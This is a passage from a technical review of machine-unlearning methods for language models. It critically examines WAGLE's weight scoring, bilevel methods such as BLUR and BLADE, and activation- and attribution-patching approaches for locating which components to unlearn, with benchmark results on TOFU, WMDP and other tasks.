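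This is good evidence for the method but weaker evidence for the diagnosis, because the experiments compared the method with adapters initialised from row-averaged Fisher scores and didn't test a mask of individual weights. The objection also doesn't rule out all uses of gradients. For a single input, the gradient of a weight matrix contains that input's whole representation, and its direction is lost only when a method takes the absolute value or square of each entry. MemFlex's cosine similarity keeps some of this directional information.

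Directions can overlap too, because the representations of forgotten and retained facts about the same subject may point almost the same way, and then no eigenvector separates them. Even on the standard benchmarks, the balance is sensitive to $\beta$. WMDP cybersecurity accuracy was 30.1% with $\beta=0.3$, but 38.2% with 0.1 and 36.6% with 0.5. On biosecurity, ReGLU left Zephyr-7B at 41.8% accuracy, well above the 29.3% that Li and colleagues reached with CUT, which scores no weights and also stayed within the 95% limit on utility.

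## Including the effect on utility in the score

The gradient ratio includes the retain set in the score by dividing one gradient by another. Jia and colleagues wanted to derive the balance between forgetting and utility from an optimization problem instead. Their method, WAGLE, treats forgetting as the objective and utility as a constraint. It scores each weight by how much rescaling it would change the forget loss if the model stayed at the minimum of its retain loss.

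### One problem inside another

Let $\epsilon$ be a list of multipliers, one per weight, so that the model runs with the weights $\epsilon\odot\theta$. A multiplier of 1 leaves its weight alone, 1.01 raises it by one per cent, and 0 deletes it. Jia and colleagues want to know

$$\ell_f(\epsilon\odot\theta^*(\epsilon)) - \ell_f(\theta^*(\mathbf{1})) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\, \ell_r(\epsilon\odot\theta).$$

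The constraint is the lower level of the problem, which finds the underlying weights that minimize the retain loss for any given multipliers. The upper level then measures how the rescaling changes the forget loss. Jia and colleagues assume that when all multipliers are 1, the lower-level solution is the original model, $\theta_o$.

Solving this exactly would take a training run for every weight, so they approximate it. A first-order Taylor expansion around $\epsilon=\mathbf{1}$ gives, for a change in one multiplier,

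$$\text{change in } \ell_f \approx (\epsilon_i-1)\; g_i^f\left(\theta_i+\frac{d\theta_i^*}{d\epsilon_i}\right),$$

where $g_i^f$ is now the gradient of the forget loss. The bracket has two parts because a multiplier acts in two ways: it scales the weight directly, and it changes the weight that the lower level would choose. (In full, it could also change all the other weights. The next assumption rules that out.)

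The second part is the implicit gradient. At its minimum, the retain loss has a gradient of zero for any choice of multipliers. Differentiating that condition gives

$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} = -\,\nabla^2_{\epsilon\theta}\,\ell_r \left[\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}\,\ell_r\right]^{-1}.$$

The matrix in brackets is the Hessian, which holds every second derivative of the retain loss and, like the full Fisher matrix, is far too large to compute. Jia and colleagues assume that it equals $\gamma I$, meaning that the loss has the same curvature $\gamma$ along every weight and that weights don't interact. Inverting it then means dividing by $\gamma$. They take the other factor from Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Model Pruning via Bi-level Optimization*, who had shown in a pruning problem that it reduces to the ordinary gradient. The implicit gradient becomes $-g_i^r/\gamma$, and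 the score is

$$S_i = g_i^f\left(\theta_i-\frac{g_i^r}{\gamma}\right).$$

If the curvature were $\gamma$, $\theta_i - g_i^r/\gamma$ would be the value of that weight that minimizes the retain loss. The score is therefore weight times gradient, with the weight replaced by this value.

### A gap in the derivation

The last step doesn't follow from WAGLE's assumption that the Hessian is $\gamma I$. The mixed derivative has two terms, and at $\epsilon=\mathbf{1}$ it equals $\mathrm{diag}(g^r)+\mathrm{diag}(\theta)\,\nabla^2\ell_r$. Zhang and colleagues can drop the second term because they set the Hessian to zero. Their $\gamma$ comes from a penalty $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ that they add to the lower level. WAGLE has no such penalty, and under its assumption the second term is $\gamma\theta_i$ for each weight. Keeping that term changes the implicit gradient to $-g_i^r/\gamma-\theta_i$.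 The $-\theta_i$ cancels the $\theta_i$ already in the score, leaving only $-g_i^f g_i^r/\gamma$. At a true minimum of the retain loss $g_i^r$ is zero, so every weight scores zero.

The two-level problem as written has no sensitivity to measure, because retraining can undo any rescaling of a weight except a deletion. If a multiplier rises from 1 to 1.01, for example, the lower level can reduce the weight from 0.8 to about 0.792, which keeps the product at 0.8. Adding the penalty that Zhang and colleagues used would fix the algebra. But a model at the minimum of the penalized loss has $g_i^r=-\gamma\theta_i$, so the score becomes $2\theta_i g_i^f$, which is just weight times gradient with a constant factor of 2.

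The formula is thus a heuristic motivated by the two-level problem, and the evidence for it has to come from experiments. It can still be useful because it combines the three quantities that matter and needs only one gradient from each set.

### What γ does to the ranking

The balance between the two terms depends on $\gamma$, which Jia and colleagues set by hand. They chose $10^{-6}$ for TOFU and WMDP, $10^4$ for removing the Harry Potter novels and $10^6$ for reducing toxic output. The three invented weights from the comparison of gradient scores show what this does. (Their forget gradients are those of the training loss. For a forget loss with the sign reversed, all the scores change sign and keep their size.)

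| $\gamma$ | Weight A | Weight B | Weight C | Largest in size | Smallest in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | −0.20 | 0.051 | B | C |
| $10^{-6}$ | −20,000 | −250,000 | −9,000 | B | C |
| $10^{4}$ | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.06 | A | B |

At $10^{-6}$, the product of the two gradients dominates the score, and B ranks first because it matters a great deal to both sets. At $10^4$, the retain gradient has almost no effect, so the score depends on weight times gradient and A ranks first.

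More realistic numbers give the same result. For a weight of 0.02, the retain term is larger at $\gamma=10^{-6}$ whenever the retain gradient exceeds $2\times10^{-8}$. At $\gamma=10^4$, the gradient would have to exceed 200. If the whole retain gradient of a model with 6.7 billion weights has length 1, a typical entry is about $10^{-5}$, far from both limits. So in the published settings the formula hardly balances the two terms. On TOFU and WMDP it ranks weights by $|g_i^f g_i^r|$, and on the other two tasks by $|\theta_i g_i^f|$, which ignores the retain set.

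Jia and colleagues justify their settings of $\gamma$ by how well the retain set represents the training data. On TOFU it represents the data well, so the model is already near a minimum of the retain loss and the gradients are small. They estimate curvature from squared gradients and therefore infer a small $\gamma$. But a small average gradient doesn't imply low curvature, since at a sharp minimum the gradient is zero and the curvature is high. It is also unclear why WMDP, which retains general text unrelated to the hazards, should get the small value while the Harry Potter task, which retains general web text, gets the large one. Their sensitivity test varied $\gamma$ with refusal training as the unlearning method. Forgetting improved with smaller values on TOFU and with larger ones on Harry Potter. The plots show only forgetting, so readers can't tell how each value affected utility.

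Selecting B looks like the opposite of the stated aim of finding weights that are crucial for unlearning and have little effect on the model's original utility. A signed ranking might have avoided this, but Jia and colleagues rank the scores by magnitude, which, like the gradient ratio, doesn't account for whether the two gradients agree in sign. A fourth weight, D, with a forget gradient of 0.5 and a retain gradient of −0.5, would be ideal to change, because raising the loss on the forget set through D lowers the loss on the retain set. At $\gamma=10^{-6}$, D's score has the same magnitude as B's.

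Dine, Furon and Faure (2025), in *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients*, use this sign. They also minimize an unlearning objective subject to a limit on the retain loss, and they allow a weight to change only if the same move improves both. Their mask would accept D and reject A, B and C. For a small enough step, such an update provably does not increase the retain loss on the data used to compute it. They tested the method on image classifiers and found that the signs are hard to determine from a single batch. The signs probably agreed for about a quarter of the weights, probably disagreed for another quarter, and were unclear for the remaining half.

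Changing B can still work if training on the retain loss repairs the damage. How much the ranking matters depends on how many weights the mask leaves out.

### A mask that covers most of the model

Once they have the scores, Jia and colleagues set $m_i=1$ for the highest and 0 for the rest, then solve

$$\min_\theta\; \ell_f\big(D_f;\, m\odot\theta+(1-m)\odot\theta_o\big)+\lambda\,\ell_r\big(D_r;\, m\odot\theta+(1-m)\odot\theta_o\big).$$

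This is the usual weighted sum with a mask, so it works with any forget loss, but the utility constraint affects only the choice of weights. During unlearning, only the penalty $\lambda$, which is 1 in nearly every run, limits how much the retain loss can rise.

In a search on each task, the best mask size for WAGLE typically lay between 80% and 95% of all weights, so in practice the method chooses which 5% to 20% to freeze. Smaller masks led to less forgetting, and the best size depended on the forget loss. WAGLE lists two limitations: it has no automatic way to choose the mask size and no precise estimate for $\gamma$.

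This helps explain the small $\gamma$. The frozen weights are those where at least one of the two gradients is close to zero. If the forget gradient is close to zero, freezing the weight protects utility and gives up almost no forgetting. If the retain gradient is close to zero, the weight resembles C, and freezing it gives up some of the forgetting that would harm utility least. The score does not distinguish these cases. Freezing also matters more than the tiny gradients suggest, because the AdamW optimizer divides each step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. A weight with a small but steady gradient can therefore move as far as one with a large gradient, whereas under plain gradient descent it would barely move.

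Computing the mask took 4.2 minutes on Llama-2-7B, while the unlearning run took about 30 minutes on two A6000 GPUs. As with GRIN, searching over mask sizes takes far longer than computing the scores.

### Results on TOFU

In the main test, Jia and colleagues removed 10% of TOFU's authors from the chat version of Llama-2-7B, combining WAGLE in turn with gradient difference, NPO and preference optimization (PO), which here means training the model to refuse. They summarize each run with two averages between 0 and 1. The forgetting average covers four measures: wrong answers on the forget set, lack of word overlap with the original answers, a membership inference score, and a statistical test of how differently the model treats forgotten and retained questions. The utility average covers accuracy and word overlap on the retained authors, real authors and world facts. The original model scores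 0.245 for forgetting and 0.904 for utility.

| Weights changed (forgetting / utility) | Gradient difference | NPO | PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.516 / 0.812 | 0.958 / 0.562 | 0.723 / 0.889 |
| Random mask | 0.495 / 0.809 | 0.955 / 0.423 | 0.719 / 0.877 |
| Kept by pruning (Wanda) | 0.275 / 0.882 | 0.329 / 0.863 | 0.663 / 0.706 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.317 / 0.866 | 0.940 / 0.680 | 0.722 / 0.867 |
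| WAGLE | 0.535 / 0.813 | 0.960 / 0.619 | 0.742 / 0.894 |

WAGLE beats changing all the weights on both averages with all three losses. But most of the margins are about two points or less, and the figures are averages of six runs, reported without any measure of spread, so it is hard to know how many of these margins would hold if the runs were repeated.

The forgetting averages also hide which measures improved. With gradient difference, the whole gain came from the statistical test, whose score rose from 0.427 to 0.527. The share of wrong answers on the forget set fell from 25.0% to 24.5%, so the model still answered about three-quarters of those questions correctly, and its answers overlapped slightly more with the original answers. With PO, most of the gain came from the same test. Jia and colleagues count any detectable difference between forgotten and retained questions as success.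 TOFU's own version of the test compares the unlearned model with the retrained reference, which would also detect unlearning that had gone too far.

WAGLE produces a large gain in utility only with NPO, where it adds nearly six points. Accuracy on the retained authors was 85.8% before unlearning, and NPO reduced it to 52.5% without WAGLE and 59.1% with it, so most of the damage remained. In one example, the model answered a question about a forgotten author with only unreadable characters, with or without the mask. Its answer to a question about a retained author was garbled without the mask and fluent with it. IBM Research, where three of the WAGLE team worked, announced that the method finds the right components "without compromising overall utility". That claim is fair for PO, where utility fell by one point, but not for NPO, where it fell by 28.

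The comparison with a random mask tests whether it matters which weights are changed. WAGLE did better than the random mask in every case, and under NPO its utility was almost 20 points higher. The random mask's own result under NPO makes this weaker evidence for WAGLE's choice of weights. Freezing a small, arbitrary part of the model should make little difference, and with gradient difference and PO that was the case, but under NPO it lowered utility by 14 points compared with freezing nothing. Either freezing arbitrary weights is surprisingly harmful with this loss, or NPO's results vary widely with small changes to a run. If they do vary that much, WAGLE's six-point gain over freezing nothing could be partly luck.

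LoRA adapters, which use no attribution, are competitive with WAGLE under NPO, keeping six points more utility but scoring two points lower on forgetting. With gradient difference, they produced very little forgetting. Wanda failed with both gradient difference and NPO, which matches what Jia and colleagues had found in their first experiments with pruning scores.

### Results on hazardous knowledge

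On WMDP, the gains in utility were much larger. The table gives Zephyr-7B's average accuracy on the biosecurity and cybersecurity questions and on MMLU.

| Loss and weights changed | Hazardous questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.0% | 58.2% |
| Gradient difference, all | 34.4% | 44.6% |
| Gradient difference, LoRA | 32.2% | 43.5% |
| Gradient difference, WAGLE | 31.3% | 55.3% |
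| NPO, all | 31.3% | 37.5% |
| NPO, LoRA | 46.4% | 52.5% |
| NPO, WAGLE | 29.7% | 50.3% |

With either loss, WAGLE kept the MMLU score over ten points higher than changing all the weights did, and removed slightly more of the hazardous knowledge. These are the paper's most impressive results, but Jia and colleagues didn't include a random mask in this experiment, so the improvement could come from choosing the right weights or from changing fewer of them.

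The unmasked runs were also weak. The unmasked NPO run used a $\lambda$ of 4, which should have protected utility better than the value of 1 used with WAGLE, but MMLU still fell by 20 points. Anjarlekar and Pombra's unmasked NPO run on the same model lowered MMLU by only 1.4 points. They removed only cybersecurity knowledge, which is easier, but the difference suggests that better tuning could have achieved much of WAGLE's improvement without a mask. Li and colleagues had already done better without a mask, using CUT. WAGLE left accuracy on the biosecurity questions at 32.2% with gradient difference and 30.2% with NPO, while CUT left it at 29.3% and lost less MMLU accuracy than either.

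### Copyrighted text and toxic output

The other two tests used PO. In the first, Jia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the Harry Potter series, then unlearned 200 passages of 512 tokens each. Word overlap between the model's continuations and the books fell from 0.165 to 0.074 when all the weights could change and to 0.043 with WAGLE. Average accuracy on a set of general reasoning tasks fell from 61.3% to 60.9% without the mask and to 60.5% with it. In a sample continuation, the WAGLE model declined to generate copyrighted content and offered to help if the user held the rights. Such a refusal produces low overlap whether or not the model still retains the text.

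For the second, they trained Llama-2-7B to unlearn 200 toxic responses. On one set of prompts, a classifier's average toxicity score fell from 0.103 to 0.092 when they updated all the weights, and to 0.067 when they updated only those selected by WAGLE. On another set, it fell from 0.071 to 0.066 with all the weights and to 0.054 with WAGLE. General accuracy was one point lower with WAGLE than without it.

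Neither test included a random mask for comparison. The pruning method Wanda ignores the forget set when selecting weights, yet it beat the unmasked run on Harry Potter, with an overlap of 0.063, and on the first set of toxic prompts, with 0.077. Some of the benefit on these tasks may therefore come from freezing part of the model, regardless of which part. Because $\gamma$ was so large here, these results test weight times gradient, not the effect of including utility in the score.

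WAGLE (2024) gave the broadest evidence yet that a mask could improve unlearning in language models. It produced more forgetting than full fine-tuning in all seven combinations of task and loss, and utility rose or fell only slightly. Only the TOFU experiments gave evidence that the choice of weights caused the improvement. Later comparisons disagree. *CLUE* (2025) reports that WAGLE and other localized methods preserve utility better than ordinary fine-tuning, while *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) calls the effectiveness of localized unlearning uncertain.

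### Which weights WAGLE selected

Jia and colleagues also mapped which weights WAGLE selected for TOFU, using PO and a mask of 80%. In attention, WAGLE favoured the value and output projections, which carry information forward, over the queries and keys, which determine which positions to attend to. It also selected many MLP weights and favoured the early and middle layers. Jia and colleagues call this pattern a fingerprint of unlearning and note that selecting the largest weights produces quite a different pattern.

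The mask is so large that even a matrix with every weight selected is only a quarter above the average, so the differences are necessarily mild. Because $\gamma$ is small, the map shows where the forget and retain gradients are both large. This may reflect which parts of the network respond to training in general more than where it stores facts about the forgotten authors. GRIN's selection showed no such preference for particular layers.

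### Using two levels during unlearning

WAGLE's two levels disappear once the mask is ready. Later methods kept them for the unlearning itself, and their designers disagree about the order. Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, reversed it, although two of them had worked on WAGLE:

$$\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\; \ell_r(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Theta=\arg\min_\theta\, \ell_f(\theta).$$

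Among the models that forget as well as possible, the method searches for the one with the lowest retain loss. The paper argues that if a law requires the removal of someone's data, partial removal is unacceptable even if it preserves more utility. It calls the opposite order, putting retain loss before forgetting, a poor modelling choice both in concept and on the data tested.

They also object to the fixed $\lambda$ of the weighted sum. During NPO on MUSE's news articles, the combined update kept switching between favouring the forget loss and the retain loss. The two gradients mostly conflicted, so a step that lowered one loss tended to raise the other, as at weight B. BLUR therefore takes a full step on the forget loss and adds only the part of the retain gradient perpendicular to the forget gradient, which to a first approximation cannot undo the forgetting.

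The small example meant to show that a weighted sum is inadequate is less convincing. The forget loss is $|\theta-1|+|\theta+1|$, which is lowest anywhere between −1 and 1, and the retain loss is $(\theta-2)^2$. The two-level answer is $\theta=1$. Weighting the forget loss by 0.5 gives 1.5, outside that range, but every finite weight of 1 or more gives exactly 1. The sum works here because the forget loss has a sharp corner at 1. With smooth losses, a fixed weight generally gets close to the constraint without meeting it.

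Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, put utility back in the lower level because bilevel methods usually take several lower-level steps for each upper-level step. If forgetting were the lower-level problem, training would take several destructive steps in a row, with no steps in between to preserve utility. BLADE first takes several steps that lower the retain loss, then a single smaller step that forgets. It also sets a budget for the retain loss, equal to a multiple of the average loss over the first round of retain steps. The penalty on the retain loss rises quickly when the loss exceeds this budget and falls slowly afterwards.

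On the Harry Potter task in MUSE, BLADE scored 0.818 on a combined measure of forgetting and retained knowledge, against 0.742 for BLUR with NPO. The two methods also use different forget losses, and BLADE trains only low-rank adapters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the order. A third method did better than BLADE on the news articles.

Part of the disagreement is about what to do when a model can't both forget the data and stay useful. Suppose removing a patient's records completely would raise the retain loss by half. BLUR's formulation allows that increase to remove all the records, whereas BLADE's stops at the budget and leaves some of them in the model.

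## Finding responsible components by changing activations

Gradient scores, including WAGLE's, predict how the loss would respond if a weight changed. Researchers who study how networks compute their answers often intervene more directly, by changing an activation (the output of one component, such as an attention head or an MLP layer, on one input) and checking whether the model's answer changes. The weights stay fixed during this search. Unlearning then updates only the weights of the components whose activations changed the answer.

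### Activation patching on a single fact

The standard technique is activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The experimenter also needs an altered prompt that differs only in the fact, such as "The Louvre is in", where the answer is "Paris". The usual measure is the difference between the logits of the two answers, a logit being the model's raw score for a token before it converts scores to probabilities. With invented numbers, the procedure is:

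1. Run the Colosseum prompt and save every activation. The logits are 14 for "Rome" and 9 for "Paris", a difference of 5.
2. Run the Louvre prompt. The logits are 7 and 12, a difference of −5.
3. Run the Louvre prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its saved value, for example the output of the tenth MLP at the last token of the landmark's name. The logits are now 11 and 9, a difference of 2.
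4. Compute how much of the answer has returned:

$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{altered}}}{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{altered}}}=\frac{2-(-5)}{5-(-5)}=0.7.$$

5. Repeat for every component and position of interest, and average over many facts.

Which components the experiment finds depends on how the prompt is altered. Replacing the English prompt with an Italian one would find the components that track the language. Replacing "in the city of" with "in the country of" would find those that determine which property of the Colosseum the model recalls. To make a model forget one detail about a person but keep the rest, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fine-Grained Forgetting*, pair a question about that detail with another question about the same person. If they had used a different person, they would also have found components that recognise the person.

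Causal tracing, the version that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, adds random noise to the input vectors of the subject's name instead of changing the wording of a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability that GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) gave the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the model's internal state at layer 15 for the last token of the name brought back 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject while processing its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. The noise level must be chosen carefully, because with slightly less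 noise the model can still recover the right answer.

Experimenters can also copy activations the other way, from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run, to see which ones break the answer. The two directions can give different results. If two heads can each supply "Rome" on their own, restoring either one brings the answer back, but breaking only one changes nothing. If the model needs both heads, breaking either one destroys the answer, but restoring only one does nothing. Real models have the first kind of redundancy. When researchers disable an important head, backup heads may take over, in one case making up for about 70% of the loss. An unlearning method has to deal with the backups too, so a search that only breaks components can miss part of its target.

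Restoring has a different weakness. On the clean prompt, a late component receives what the earlier layers computed, so restoring its saved activation can bring back "Rome" even if the component only passes the answer along.

### Replacing many runs with one gradient

Each patch requires its own run of the model. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test, according to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once with a first-order approximation:

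$$\hat\Delta=(a_{\text{copied}}-a)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a},$$

where $a$ is the activation in the current run, $a_{\text{copied}}$ its value in the other run and $m$ the logit difference. If a neuron's activation is 0.5 on the Louvre prompt and 2.5 on the Colosseum prompt, and the gradient is 0.6, copying it should raise the logit difference by about 1.2. Two forward passes and one backward pass provide these estimates for every component. With $a_{\text{copied}}$ set to zero, the formula becomes the activation-times-gradient score for a neuron, apart from the sign.

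Like that score, it can miss large effects where the gradient is close to zero. This happens when a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, although copying in a different activation could redirect that attention completely. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. A component's direct effect on the answer can also oppose its effect through later layers. If the two nearly cancel, a small error in one can make the estimate far too small. To address this, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. They recommend ranking components by the estimates, then checking the top ones with real patching.

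The estimates are least accurate on factual prompts, the kind that matters most for unlearning facts. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared them with real patching in models of up to nine billion parameters. On the five most important components, the average error was 15–22% of the range of true effects when the task was to complete a sentence with the right name, and 42–69% on factual prompts. They traced most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to a patch, and corrected for it with second derivatives. On Llama-3.1-8B, this cut the error from 20% to 4% for names but only from 53% to 49% for facts. They altered the factual prompts by inserting a random token at a fixed position, so swapping closely matched subjects, such as the Colosseum and the Louvre, might give smaller errors. The estimates can also rank components roughly correctly even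 when their sizes are wrong. On factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B, where the error was 52%, the estimated and true rankings of attention heads had a correlation of 0.72.

### Scoring connections and assembling a circuit

Attribution patching can also score edges, the connections that carry one component's output to a later component. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) called this edge attribution patching (EAP) in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. EAP recovered known circuits about as well as slower methods or better, even though its scores for individual edges poorly matched the effects measured by actual patching. In a small model, the scores explained only 27% of the variation in those effects.

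Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined EAP with integrated gradients to deal with gradients near zero. Their method, EAP-IG, scores the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ as

$$(z'_u-z_u)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v}\bigg|_{x'+\frac{k}{m}(x-x')}.$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and altered prompts, $z_v$ is the input of $v$, and $L$ is a loss, such as the negative logit difference. The gradients come from runs on blends of the two prompts' input vectors, $x$ and $x'$. Each run provides gradients for all the edges because the blending happens at the input. Hanna and colleagues use five steps, so EAP-IG takes about five times as many gradient calculations as EAP. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and actually patching each one on 50 prompt pairs would take 1.6 million runs.

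To assemble a circuit, they average the scores over the prompt pairs and use a greedy search to select edges with large positive or negative scores. They then delete any component left without an input or an output. Finally, they run the clean prompt with every edge outside the circuit carrying its activation from the altered prompt. The circuit's faithfulness is the share of the original behaviour that remains. In the Colosseum example, a circuit that keeps the logit difference at 3.5 has a faithfulness of 0.85, which is their target for circuits containing 1–2% of the edges.

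On prompts that ask for the country of a capital city, EAP-IG's circuits scored at least 0.2 higher on faithfulness than EAP's at every size. On a name-completion task, circuits from both methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits based on real patching quickly passed 0.8. A later benchmark, *MIB* (2025), found that attribution methods and methods that train a mask located circuits better than the other approaches it compared.

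Faithfulness is an incomplete test for unlearning because it shows only that a circuit is enough to produce the answer. The model may have other routes to the same answer, and unlearning has to block those too. Converting a circuit into a mask also loses detail, because an edge has no weights of its own. For example, MANSU, the method in *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026), uses EAP-IG scores from 50 forget examples to select five whole MLP layers.

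### Looking a fact up and extracting it

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed et al., 2024) tested whether causal tracing and attribution patching find the right place to unlearn facts. The researchers call both methods output tracing, because they judge a component by its effect on the final answer. Their alternative is based on a two-stage account of recall. Early MLPs look up facts about a subject and add them to the model's internal representation of it. Later attention heads and MLPs then extract the fact the prompt asks for and turn it into an output token. They expected unlearning to be more robust if it changed only the lookup stage, because a fact left inside the model might still reach the output another way.

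Guo and colleagues worked with Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. One dataset contains 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the athlete's sport from the model's activations. The probes' accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B and between layers 2 and 8 in the other two models, so they chose the MLPs in those layers. The other dataset, CounterFact, contains facts of many kinds, and the answers don't fall into a few classes that a probe could learn, so they used path patching, which changes only the connection between two components. They first found the components that directly affect the answer's logit, then the MLPs that affect the answer through those components.

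All the updates combined a loss on the targeted facts with losses to preserve performance on the other facts and general text. One experiment aimed to make the models forget every basketball player's sport. The output-tracing, lookup and random selections contained the same number of weights.

| Weights changed | Basketball players, original prompt | Other athletes | Basketball players, multiple choice | MMLU |
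|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 100.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 99.8% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 99.5% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 99.4% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| All weights | 0.0% | 98.5% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

After unlearning guided by attribution patching, the model never named the right sport in the original sentence, but it still chose the right sport from four options 77% of the time. Changing the lookup MLPs removed the knowledge in both formats. Changing all the weights also largely removed it, leaving multiple-choice accuracy at 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The main advantage of changing the lookup MLPs instead of all the weights was an MMLU score 1.8 points higher. Changing randomly selected weights removed almost none of the knowledge, but this test used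 the learning rate tuned for causal tracing, so random selection might have worked better with a learning rate tuned for it.

A model could also pass this task by never answering "basketball", because every basketball player was in the forget set and none was in the retain set. Another task avoids this loophole by assigning a new, false sport to 16 or 64 athletes from all three sports. The lookup method had its clearest success on this task. With it, the model gave the new answer to multiple-choice questions over 40 percentage points more often than with the other methods. The methods differed much less when the task was to relabel every player of one sport as a golfer.

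On CounterFact, Guo and colleagues replaced 16 or 64 facts. Changing the lookup MLPs again worked best on multiple-choice questions, and it caused slightly fewer errors on similar facts that should have stayed the same. It also worked best on reworded prompts, except that a random selection did better when they edited the 64 facts in four batches.

To test relearning, they retrained the edited models on the true sports of half of the athletes whose sports had been changed, then asked about the other half. Accuracy on the other half returned to as much as 63% in models edited using causal tracing, but only to about 20% in models whose lookup MLPs were edited. Guessing among the three sports would score 33%. In the full comparison, though, models with changes to all weights, all MLPs or random components resisted relearning nearly as well as those with changes to the lookup MLPs. The CounterFact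 results didn't distinguish the methods, because no model relearned more than 7% of the facts.

The experiments therefore give strong evidence against using output tracing to choose where to unlearn, and weaker evidence that choosing the lookup layers is better than making no selection. The first finding is consistent with earlier doubts about whether causal tracing shows where to edit a fact.

### Why output tracing selected the wrong components

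A component near the end of the network can have a large, direct effect on the answer for every fact in the dataset. The lookup is spread over several early layers, and each layer affects the answer only through later components. Ranking components by their effect on the output therefore tends to place extraction above lookup. Changing the extraction components stops the model from completing "plays the sport of", but the model can still use the same stored fact through different components when it answers a multiple-choice question.

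Probe results support this explanation. After edits guided by output tracing, probes on the early layers still identified the original sport with almost 100% accuracy. Probes were least able to recover it after edits to the lookup MLPs. On Gemma-2-9B, however, changing all the weights or random MLPs made the sport about as hard to recover.

Guo and colleagues also counted the weights each method had selected from each mechanism for 16 CounterFact facts. Attribution patching had selected 60% of the weights in the extraction MLPs and 9% of those in the lookup MLPs, as the explanation predicts. Causal tracing fits the explanation less well, because it had selected 30% of the extraction MLPs and 36% of the lookup MLPs. The counts match the dimensions of Gemma-2-9B, the only model where causal tracing scored lookup layers highly on this dataset. Even so, selecting some lookup layers may not help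 if training can meet its objective more easily by changing the extraction layers selected with them.

Finding the lookup layers was less automatic than computing a gradient ratio because it required manual analysis of each model and dataset. Probing requires answers that fall into a few categories, and path patching requires someone to decide which components count as the extraction stage.

### Scaling attention heads

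ALMPU, by Tian and Zhou (2026), in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, finds components by training changes to their activations instead of copying activations between prompts. With the model's weights frozen, it multiplies the output $z$ of each attention head by adjustable factors,

$$z \leftarrow (1+A)\odot z,$$

and trains the factors $A$ to lower the loss on the forget set, with a penalty that keeps most of them near zero. Heads whose factors grow largest count as most sensitive. This resembles NeuMuter's multipliers for MLP neurons, except that NeuMuter trains them to raise the forget loss. ALMPU needs no altered prompts, so it can use ordinary documents.

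ALMPU unlearns with RMU, a later version of Li and colleagues' CUT, which pushes one layer's activations on the forget set towards a random vector. It alternates these updates with training small additions to the selected heads' outputs to restore the original predictions, so each round of unlearning has to counter an attempt to undo it. The selected heads don't determine which weights change.

Tian and Zhou removed biosecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B, which originally answered 64.6% of the WMDP questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 29.9% with ALMPU and 29.1% with plain RMU. After fine-tuning on ten examples from the forget set, it rose to 33.3% with ALMPU and 48.4% with RMU. After fifty, it was 57.8% and 63.9%, so ALMPU delayed the recovery but didn't prevent it. They also varied which heads received the additions:

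| Heads | After unlearning | After 25 examples | After 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by ALMPU | 29.9% | 46.6% | 57.8% |
| Random 25% | 30.8% | 54.9% | 61.8% |
| Random 75% | 35.7% | 47.8% | 59.7% |
| All | 36.1% | 45.2% | 56.9% |

Unlearning with the selected heads gave the lowest accuracy immediately afterward, while using all the heads gave slightly better protection against relearning. The difference between the selected heads and a random 75% of heads was small by the end. Tian and Zhou report no MMLU score or other measure of general ability, so the effect on utility is unknown.

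### Freezing layers after causal tracing

Agrawal and Huang (2025), in *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, used causal tracing to choose which layers to train in an unlearning competition. The organisers had trained OLMo models with one and seven billion parameters on the three kinds of text in the LUME benchmark. Agrawal and Huang traced 125 questions, such as requests for a person's social security number, and found that restoring activations in layers 0 to 5 brought back the answers. They trained those layers to forget and froze the later ones, increasing the weight on the retain loss whenever that loss rose.

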